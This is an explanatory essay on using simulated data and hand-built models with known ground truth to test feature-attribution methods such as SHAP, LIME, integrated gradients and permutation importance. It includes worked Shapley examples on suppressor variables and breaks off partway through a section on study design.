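# Simulation studies of interpretability methods: testing explanations where the right answer is known

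## What a simulation study of an explanation method is, and why one is needed

Machine learning fits a model to many examples, each pairing some inputs (the features) with an outcome to predict (the target), by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the outcomes. The most accurate models, such as deep neural networks or ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, are usually too complicated for anyone to see how they reach a prediction. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which take a trained model, often with data, and return a statement about how the model works or why it gave a particular output. These are also called interpretability methods, and the field is often called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI).

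A simulation study tests an explanation method on a case where the researcher already knows the answer. The researcher either writes down the data-generating process, which is the rule, including its random part, that produces the inputs and the target, or builds a model whose workings they choose. They then apply the method and check its explanation against the ground truth, the answer that follows from the construction. "Simulation" here means simulated data and models, not simulated users, which are programs that stand in for the people who read explanations.

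A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the model rated a particular patient as high-risk. It usually takes the form of a feature attribution, which scores each feature by how much it contributed to that prediction. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as which measurements matter across all patients. Its counterpart to feature attribution is global feature importance, which gives each feature one score for the whole dataset. A feature's local and global scores can differ a good deal, because in a nonlinear model the contribution of one feature depends on the values of the others.

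### Judging explanations without an answer key

Researchers can check a model's predictions by holding back some data and counting the model's errors on it. This doesn't work for an explanation of a model trained on real data, because the dataset doesn't contain the correct explanation. People can't simply supply it from their own judgement either. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for image classifiers, gives the example of a network that labels birds. An outline of the bird drawn by hand may not be the right heatmap, because the network may also have learned to use the background.

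Intuition can mislead people about whether an explanation is correct. *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) recounts a study of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This is medically false, but it was true of the data, because the hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively and fewer of them died. The researchers could see that the model had learned this pattern because they had used a type of model whose terms anyone can plot and inspect. If the model had been a black box and an attribution method had reported that asthma lowered the predicted risk, a doctor might well have dismissed the method as broken, even though it had described the model correctly.

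*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general problem with two heatmaps of a bird photograph. An odd-looking heatmap may come from a flawed model that the method explained faithfully, or from a sound model that it explained badly. A sensible-looking heatmap may mean that the model and the method both work, or that both have failed.

Even so, explanations have often been judged only by whether they look sensible. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in five included a study with users. A separate review of 381 papers, cited in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), found that only 5% explicitly focused on deeper evaluation.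 Murdoch and colleagues call the usual examples "cherry-picked" and the resulting claims unfalsifiable. They also cite a finding that many popular methods produced similar heatmaps for a trained network and for one with random weights, and that the heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector. Edges in a photograph tend to follow the object, so the heatmaps looked plausible whatever the network had learned.

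### The proposal: build the answer in

Murdoch and colleagues separate two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The model may poorly approximate the relationships in the data, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or the explanation may poorly describe the model. For the second, they introduce the term descriptive accuracy, the degree to which a method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine-learning models". They also require relevancy, which means that the explanation must give a particular audience insight into its problem. Researchers can measure predictive accuracy on held-out data, but they have no such ready measure of descriptive accuracy, so Murdoch and colleagues bring in simulation.

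Their recipe is to define a simple generative process, train the model on a large amount of data from it, and confirm that the model generalises almost perfectly to new data from the same process. The next step is to apply the explanation method and check whether it recovers aspects of the process. They cite work that did this for interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In that work, researchers built known interactions into a suite of processes, trained neural networks on the data, and checked whether their method found those interactions.

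The study depends on the third step because the researcher knows the process that generated the data but can't directly see what the model has learned. A model that predicts new cases almost without error has probably learned the rule that generated them. If the explanation then disagrees with the rule, the researcher has reason to suspect the explanation method. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that plants known signals in artificial time series, is based on the same inference. If the planted signal is the only thing that distinguishes the classes and the model is accurate, the model "likely relies" on that signal.

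The hedge "likely" partly explains why Murdoch and colleagues call simulation only a "partial solution". They claim only that an accurate model has probably recovered "some aspects" of the process, and they assume a proper set-up, a sufficiently powerful model and enough data. The test also does not assess relevancy.

When the process is noisy, it makes sense to apply the accuracy condition by comparing the model with the best accuracy the process allows. A simulation, unlike a real dataset, lets the researcher work out or at least estimate that limit. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, simulated the microbiomes (the communities of microbes that live in and on the body) of hypothetical patients, with 144 species over 50 time points, and trained a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to tell sick patients from healthy ones.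 Accuracy on held-out patients rose from 76.0% with 1,000 participants to 87.7% with 10,000. Sankaran estimates that even the best possible classifier would err 10 to 15% of the time on these data, so the model trained on 10,000 participants was already about as good as any model could be.

Some researchers object to testing explanations against a known right answer. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) lists the "true explanation" among the field's fallacies. It argues that a mismatch with the expected explanation may reveal bad behaviour by the model, and that some decisions have several equally valid explanations. The paper accepts ground truth in highly controlled settings but warns against carrying that way of thinking into real ones. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) is more sceptical and calls simulated tests of correctness unfeasible, because the field has no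 clear and usable definition of an explanation. This is fair for the field in general but too strong for the methods that simulation studies mostly examine. Those methods come with formulas or explicit fitting rules, and a formula determines the number the method should return for a given model and data distribution.

### The methods that recur

Two of them are global. Here $f$ is the model, $X_j$ is the feature of interest, $X_{-j}$ is the other features, $Y$ is the target and $L$ is the loss, which measures how bad a prediction is.

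Permutation importance, which goes back to Leo Breiman's work of 2001, is the rise in the model's average loss after someone shuffles one feature's values among the rows of the data. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

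where $\tilde X_j$ has the same distribution as $X_j$ but no connection to the other features or to the target. The model itself stays as it was.

Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, which *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) credits to Lei and colleagues (2018), removes the feature altogether and trains a new model $f_{-j}$ on what remains:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

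The two formulas look alike but can give conflicting results. Ewald and colleagues applied both to a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) predicting daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, and got two different rankings. With real data like these, an analyst can't tell from the rankings alone which one to believe.

The other three methods are local. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features in a set $F$, and $v(S)$ is the payoff when only the features in the subset $S$ take part. The share of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join:

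$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP sets $v(S)$ to the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so software approximates the sum, often by treating the features as independent. For a linear model with independent features, the exact score is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, which is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. For example, a feature with weight 2, value 5 and average 3 gets a score of 4. Because the exact scores are known, the linear case is a natural first test of any SHAP software.

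LIME fits a simple model $g$ around the one prediction in question. It creates altered copies of the input, records the complex model's output for each, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. In symbols, it chooses the $g$ that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $L$ now measures the disagreement between $g$ and $f$, $\pi_x$ supplies the weights and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The explanation consists of the coefficients of $g$. As Lundberg and Lee observe, LIME's usual settings for these ingredients are heuristic, so two users with different settings can get different explanations of the same prediction.

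Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applies to models with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. The user picks a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

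The gradient at the input can miss a feature's effect because the function may be flat there. In an example from the paper, the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ accounts for the entire output. Integrated gradients gives $x$ a score of 1. In general, its scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property known as completeness.

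A small simulation by Ewald and colleagues applies the recipe to the global methods. They generated 10,000 observations of five features. $X_2$ was an almost exact copy of $X_1$, and neither was related to the target, which depended on $X_4$ and $X_5$. A linear model with interaction terms explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data, but permutation importance still flagged $X_1$ and $X_2$ as important.

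The cause was a pair of terms in the fitted model, $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. They cancel when the two features move together, so they did not reduce accuracy. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the cancellation, and the terms then add roughly 0.26 to a mean squared error of about 0.01. LOCO avoids this because a model refitted without $X_1$ predicts just as well. Whether permutation importance was wrong here depends on whether the right answer concerns the process or the fitted model, which researchers dispute. Either way, the example is a warning for the recipe of Murdoch and colleagues, because it shows that a model can predict almost perfectly and still contain something that the process does not.

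### What simulation adds to proof, proxy metrics and user studies

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their attribution method from axioms that they thought any good attribution should satisfy. They did not rely on experiments because, they write, every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. Lundberg and Lee took a similar approach and proved that only one attribution within a broad class has three properties they consider desirable.

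Axioms rule out some explanation methods but don't determine which of the remaining ones is right. For example, suppose the inputs to $\min(x_1, x_2)$ change from a baseline of $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ to $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to $x_1$, while the Shapley approach splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

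Proofs are most useful for ruling things out. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity requires that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user of such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing at questions like whether raising a feature would raise the output. No number of simulations could establish this, but the theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, and it does not cover simple classes such as linear models. Researchers can use simulation to measure how often the method misleads on the models that training actually produces.

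Experiments can correct a theoretical estimate even when the main proof is sound, as a more recent paper shows. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, survive retraining and put every feature in order. The core argument assumes only that equally good models rank the correlated features in opposite orders. For boosted trees (trees built in sequence, each correcting the last), they make further assumptions about how often the trees use each feature, and derive that the feature chosen first gets too much credit by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that factor is about 5. Their experiments led them to correct the formula to $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the signal that a single tree captures. If $\alpha$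 were one half, the factor at the same correlation would be about 1.7.

Proxy metrics score explanations without needing ground truth. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. A common metric removes the features with the highest scores and records how far the model's output falls. But an image with patches missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason alone. Sankaran therefore insists on retraining the model on the altered data, although the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, add that two explanations can earn similar scores for fidelity, meaning agreement with the model's output, while giving inconsistent accounts of how the model works. They trace the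 unreliability of many metrics to the lack of any outside reference. With artificial data, the researcher can supply that reference, and can also remove a component without making the input unlike the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine widely used methods on synthetic images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations.

One clear advantage of proxies is that they work on the real model and the real data. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), for example, judges an explanation by whether it picks out the features that best predict the model's output. This criterion is reasonable but not the only possible one, and methods built around a similar idea will presumably do well on it.

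*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations make users more satisfied whether or not they are correct, so a user study that measures satisfaction can't test correctness. Studies that give people a task to perform do better, and Murdoch and colleagues consider human studies vital for showing relevancy. But several researchers in the review by Nauta and colleagues complain that participants tend to favour simple explanations close to what they already expected. In the pneumonia case, that preference would have counted against the correct explanation.

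Sankaran orders these tests like the stages of testing a new therapy. A general-purpose method should first pass feature-removal tests and tests on synthetic data, which correspond to work on a computer. If it passes, studies with generic users are worth paying for, and these correspond to test-tube experiments. Trials with representative users doing something close to the real task come last, like clinical trials. The main reason for this order is cost. Synthetic tests are cheap and can be repeated as often as needed, and a method that fails them when the answer is known is hardly worth the time of forty radiologists.

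Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whose taxonomy of evaluations much of the field uses, hold that computational proxies are best used after user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the type of model in question. This conflicts less with starting from synthetic tests than it seems to, because they have in mind proxies for human understanding, such as the length of an explanation, which only people can validate. A synthetic test measures whether the explanation is correct, which users cannot tell. The later stages are still needed, because a correct explanation may not help the people who use it. Sankaran also cites experiments in which people did worse at a task with AI explanations than without, because the explanations made them less critical.

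## What counts as the right answer

In the small simulation by Ewald and colleagues, permutation importance correctly described the fitted model but not the process that generated the data. Anyone who scores explanations has to decide beforehand whether they should match the model or the process.

Researchers have used three kinds of ground truth. The first is the data-generating process, where a feature counts as important if it helped to produce the target or carries information about it. The second is the function that the trained model learned, even if it differs from that process. The third is the function of a model whose weights researchers set by hand instead of training it, so that they know for certain what it computes.

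### When a model takes another route

The data-generating process is the easiest ground truth to obtain, because the researcher wrote it. But a model can predict perfectly without having learned that process. Suppose the target equals $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. The models $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ all make the same predictions on every row of data. An explanation of $f = x_2$ that gives all the credit to $x_2$ is correct about the model, but a study that uses the process as its ground truth would score it as a complete failure. Statisticians call the existence of many different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect.

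Training can easily produce a model that uses cues other than the intended one. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) generated pictures in which certain shapes appeared mostly on certain backgrounds. Image networks trained on these pictures reached 92.5% accuracy, and the attribution methods assigned about half of the credit to the background. If only the shape counted as the right answer, the methods would score lower for what appears to be an accurate explanation.

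*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) addresses this difficulty. When an explanation disagrees with the process that generated the data, the researcher can't tell whether the explanation method or the model is at fault. The paper argues that a local explanation must be true to the model, and it favours taking the right answer from a trained model simple enough to inspect, for example from the separate terms of a linear model. This removes the doubt about what the model learned. But most explanation methods are meant for models too complex to inspect, and researchers must define the right answer separately for each class of simple model.

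### Models built by hand

*Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) describes an image classifier whose weights the researchers chose themselves. They argue that a trained animal classifier may rely more on the face than on the tail, or pick up quirks of the background. They also argue that making a training set that prevented this would be harder than making their model.

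Lee and colleagues apply the idea on a larger scale. Their software pairs artificial tables with small hand-built neural networks, each isolating one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function of a program. One network computes a plain weighted sum. In another, some features cancel the effect of others. A third treats zero as a meaningful value, as a medical model should when a patient's heart rate is zero. Every network predicts its own data perfectly, so a bad explanation cannot result from a badly trained model.

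Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method's performance on a hand-built network may not carry over to real ones. In their own tests, gradient-based methods did worse on the hand-built cancelling network than on trained versions of it. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, whereas their construction drives the gradient to zero.

Knowing the function does not by itself determine the right attribution, because the score also depends on the reference value chosen for each input. Lee and colleagues derive their correct scores by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero. A feature with weight 2, value 5 and average 3 then has a correct score of 10, but SHAP, which measures from the average, gives it 4.

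### Measuring the answer by intervention

Another way to get at the learned function is to train a model in the ordinary way and then measure how it responds to controlled changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this in their framework. They distinguish the process from the behaviour of the model and choose the behaviour, even where the model relies on a spurious pattern. The true importance of a component $S_j$ of the input is the change in output when they remove it:

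$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the idea from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The training set includes birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is similar to pictures the model was trained on. They extend this to black-and-white silhouettes, to time series that trace each silhouette's outline, and to tables. Their time-series classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.63. They argue that this does not matter, because the ground truth comes from the model's responses, not from the correct labels.

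They measured agreement with the ground truth using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. On silhouettes, no method scored above 0.38. On time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and records the output, scored highest at 0.52, while a common approximation of SHAP scored 0.007. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for LIME.

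The last result is probably due to how the researchers defined the truth. For tables, "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step on a grid of 100 steps. Because the step is so small, the change in output is very nearly the gradient multiplied by the step size, so the gradient estimates almost exactly what the researchers defined as the truth. Integrated gradients instead measures the whole change from a baseline of zero, so its lower score need not indicate an error.

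The choice to remove one component at a time affects what counts as the right answer. If a model outputs 1 whenever either of two inputs is on, and both are on, removing just one doesn't change the output. Each input therefore gets a true importance of zero, although together they fully account for the output. Shapley values would split the credit between them.

### One prediction, two sets of Shapley values

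A small example brings out how far apart defensible answers can be. Let $y$ and $d$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is $y$, and the model sees two features:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$ it predicts 1, which is correct.

The feature $x_2$ is pure noise and has no statistical relationship with $y$, but it helps predict $y$ because it cancels the same noise in $x_1$. The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2$, with a mean squared error of one half, and adding $x_2$ reduces the error to zero. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

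Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical case. A patient ignores the instruction to fast before a glucose test, and the reading follows

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. A reading of 125 is typical of a diabetic who ate nothing, and also of a healthy person who ate 100 grams. Breakfast doesn't affect whether someone has diabetes, but once the doctor knows the reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it explains the high number. Anyone who took the resulting negative score for carbohydrates at face value would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

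Computing Shapley values for $x_1 - x_2$ requires the model's expected output $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of known features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to fill in the unknown features. The interventional version draws them from their overall distribution, ignoring any correlation with the known ones. The observational version draws them from their distribution given the known values. When $x_1 = 3$ is known and $x_2$ is not, the interventional version uses the overall average of $x_2$, which is 0. The observational version uses 1.5, because $y$ and $d$ have the same distribution and each is on average half of their sum.

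| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Observational $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Both | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

With two features, each one's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. The interventional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(3-0) + (1-(-2))\big] = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(-2-0) + (1-3)\big] = -2,$$

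and the observational values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1.5-0) + (1-0)\big] = 1.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0-0) + (1-1.5)\big] = -0.25.$$

Both pairs add up to the prediction of 1, as they must. The interventional values are each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The observational −0.25 comes entirely from the ordering in which $x_2$ is second, because $x_2$ adds nothing when it comes first. Someone who knows that $x_1 = 3$ expects an output of 1.5, then lowers this to 1 on learning that the noise was 2 rather than the expected 1.5.

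### True to the model or true to the data

Other researchers had already criticized both versions. Observational values can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four features of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it still received observational credit because it correlates with features the model does use. Interventional values avoid this problem, but they depend on the model's output for combinations of feature values that rarely occur. In the example above, they pair $x_1 = 3$ with values such as $x_2 = -2$, which would require $y = 5$, five standard deviations from its mean.

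Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the application. They describe interventional values as "true to the model" and observational values as "true to the data", and support each description with an experiment.

The first experiment used real loans and a model that predicts default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues set the highest-ranked features to their average values one by one and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is less informative than it looks because, in a linear model, the interventional score equals the change in the model's output (here the log odds of default) when a feature moves to its average, so that ranking does well on this test almost by definition.

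In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Interventional values did better when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, so their weaker result was partly due to the choice of model.

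The name "true to the data" is slightly misleading, however. The observational version accounts for the correlations among the features, but it can also credit features that are not informative about the target. In the worked example, it gives −0.25 to a feature that is independent of the target.

### Whether credit to a suppressor is a mistake

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) counts any credit to $x_2$ as a false positive. It requires the statistical association property, which holds when every feature a method marks as important is statistically associated with the target. By this standard, attributions of +3 and −2 are wrong, and so are +1.25 and −0.25. The paper's list of methods that fail includes Shapley values, permutation importance, LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients. It also includes a proxy metric that deletes highly scored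 pixels, because deleting a suppressor worsens the model's predictions and so makes the false positive look faithful.

Their reasons concern how people use explanations. A scientist who sees a highlighted gene will look for a link to the disease. A doctor who sees a highlighted feature she knows is irrelevant may reject a sound model. In a hiring model, a non-zero weight on sex may mean that the model uses sex to predict performance. It may also mean that the model subtracts a sex-related distortion from another measurement, which makes its output independent of sex. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in photographs. A network may use a watermark as a shortcut to the label or filter it out, and feature attributions alone don't show which.

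In one sense, the model does use $x_2$. Its coefficient is −1, so changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output. Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means in such a case. If the noise $d$ itself rises by one, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise by one and the prediction stays the same. The model subtracts $x_2$ to remove this noise, which makes the output statistically independent of $x_2$.

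Both descriptions are true, and they matter to different people. Haufe and colleagues mention a developer who wants to find the features a model uses and drop the rest. This developer needs to see credit for $x_2$, because removing that feature raises the error from zero to one half. An explanation that followed the association property would make the column look safe to delete. So the property is a sensible requirement when people want to learn about the target, but it is too strict for explanations in general. Haufe and colleagues come close to conceding this when they accept that different needs can call for different notions of correctness.

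The property also handles interactions between features poorly. If the features are two fair coin tosses and the target is 1 when they differ, neither coin alone is associated with the target, although together they determine it. Read literally, the property would count any importance assigned to either coin as an error. For this reason, Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough.

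### A simulation built around suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested the association requirement on a larger version of the two-feature example. Each observation was an image of 8 × 8 pixels. Apart from some rescaling, the value of pixel $j$ was

$$x_j = s\,a_j\,y + \frac{1-s}{2}\,(b_j\,r + e_j),$$

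where $y$ is the class, −1 or 1, $s$ sets the strength of the signal, $r$ is a random distractor unrelated to the class, and $e_j$ is noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal pattern $a$ occupied the upper left and lower left of the image. The distractor pattern $b$ occupied the upper left and upper right. A good classifier therefore reads the distractor in the upper right and subtracts it from the upper left, where it covers the signal. The right answer was the set of pixels that contain signal, so any credit in the right half of the image was a false positive.

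Wilming and colleagues drew 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, the best possible kind for these data. At the highest strength the classifiers were almost perfect. They then scored how well each method separated signal pixels from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They added a second measure that mainly punishes false positives, because a model may not need every signal pixel.

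With no signal in the data, every method performed at chance, as it should. With a strong signal, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while SHAP did moderately well. Permutation importance rated the upper right, which contained only the distractor, as more important than the lower left, which contained only signal. When Wilming and colleagues removed the signal from the lower left, so that the classifiers depended more on subtraction, the failures got worse.

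A few methods scored almost perfectly. The simplest, Pattern, replaces a linear model's weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the worked example the weights are 1 and −1 and the covariances are 1 and 0, so Pattern gives the suppressor no importance. But this simulation defines a pixel as important if it has a non-zero covariance with the target, and an accurate model's output is almost the same as the target. Pattern scored well because it estimates very nearly the quantity that the study defined as correct. The low scores for LIME and permutation importance are a reason not to read either method as evidence of association, but they don't show that either one misdescribed the classifier.

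Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's influence on a model can be worth knowing, for instance for debugging, and that their numbers will not hold everywhere. They also expect that results from the linear case will not transfer to nonlinear ones. For example, if objects of every class can appear anywhere in a picture, single pixels may carry no information about the class. Among other things, they suggest reporting only features that both an ordinary explanation method and a test of association pick out.

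### Taking the credit away

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend Pattern to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from the weights $\mathbf{w}$ of a local linear approximation such as LIME's. It then takes training examples near the case in question and computes how each feature varies with the approximation's output:

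$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x})}.$$

On XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images with known relevant regions, it clearly beat the other explanation methods in most of the nonlinear settings. But in the setting that combined shifted and rotated shapes with correlated noise, simple edge filters that ignore the model did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines, and the filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions. The researchers also tuned every method's settings against the known answers. This gives each method a fair chance, but someone who has only real data can't do it.

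The correction also removes less as the explanation becomes more local. Gjølbye and colleagues show algebraically, for a three-feature example, that the suppressor's score is zero, but their calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. If nearby examples count more, according to a Gaussian curve, the score is exactly zero only in the limit where the curve is so wide that all examples count equally. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the features get back their original weights, including the suppressor.

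Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values measure what a feature reveals about the target when someone sets the *other* features by intervening in the world, which breaks those features' links to their usual causes. (The "interventional" values above involve changing only the model's inputs.) If $x_2$ is a cause of $x_1$ in the worked example, the suppressor $x_2$ gets 0 and $x_1$ gets 1.25. These scores add up to 1.25 while the prediction is 1, so they no longer divide up the output. The method also requires the causal diagram, which is known in a simulation but often unknown for real data.

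### Each method has its own target quantity

The worked example now has four arithmetically correct answers for $x_1$ and $x_2$: 3 and −2, 1.25 and −0.25, 1 and 0, and 1.25 and 0. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a way to think about this by treating an explanation as a statistic of a function, just as the mean is a statistic of a dataset. An explanation reduces a model, a data distribution and perhaps one input to a few numbers. A model's error rate and a measure of its fairness are also statistics of this kind.

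On this view, what matters about a statistic is what one may conclude from it. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the link between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, meets this standard. They think most feature attributions do not, because all of them are supposed to show which features are "important", yet they disagree too much to all be formal versions of the same idea. *Position* likewise notes that methods often explain slightly different things, such as sensitivity or relevance.

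We can therefore fault a method only for getting its own target quantity wrong, meaning the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. If software is meant to compute interventional Shapley values, −2 is the correct value for $x_2$, and a result of −0.25 means the software has a bug. A user who takes the −2 as evidence that $x_2$ is related to $y$ has misread it. Tests that don't use ground truth also favour some target quantity. For example, at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, interventional values rank $x_2$ first, with a score of −3. They would do badly on the predictive criterion of *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, because $x_2$ alone predicts nothing about the output.

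This standard could be too lenient. Haufe and colleagues complain that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm became its own definition of importance. Such a method can never be wrong, so its inventors or testers need to state a target quantity separately from the algorithm. Showing that this quantity is useful for a given purpose takes an argument about the purpose as well as a score.

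Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can settle such matters. They call it "quite absurd" to benchmark the mean against the median to see which interprets distributions better. They are right if the two are supposed to describe different things. But the mean and median of a symmetric distribution coincide, and statisticians use simulation to find out which estimates this common centre more accurately when the data contain outliers. Different explanation methods can also have the same right answer. Chen and colleagues explained the output of the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, where the features were independent and averaged zero. Interventional and observational values were both 1, 2 and 3, so any program meant to compute either one should return those numbers.

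## Designing, running and scoring a study

Statisticians have long tested their methods by simulation, and researchers who study explanation methods can borrow their rules. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017), a guide for medical statisticians, sets out a widely used five-step plan called ADEMP. For explanation methods, the steps are to decide on the aims (what the study should find out), data-generating mechanisms (which data and models to create), estimands (what a correct explanation would report), methods (which explanation methods to compare) and performance measures (how to score them).

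### Aims

Some studies are proofs of concept, which show that a method works or fails in at least one setting. For SHAP software, that setting could be a linear model with independent features. Software that passes this test may still fail in harder settings.

Other studies are stress tests, in which the researcher tries to make the method fail. The researcher might raise the correlation between features to 0.99 or cut the sample to 50 rows, then see where the explanations go wrong. Morris and colleagues think even completely unrealistic data can be useful for this. Wilming and colleagues ran such a test with distractor images.

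A study can also compare several methods under realistic conditions to help people choose among them. This aim is the hardest to meet, because the researcher must show that the chosen data don't favour one of the methods.

### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario is one combination of data-generating process, sample size and model. Researchers usually vary the correlation among features, the interactions between them, the noise in the target, the sample size, the number of features and the class of model. Correlation matters because a model can use one feature in place of another. Noise and small samples limit what any model can learn, and irrelevant features give a method more chances to produce a false positive.

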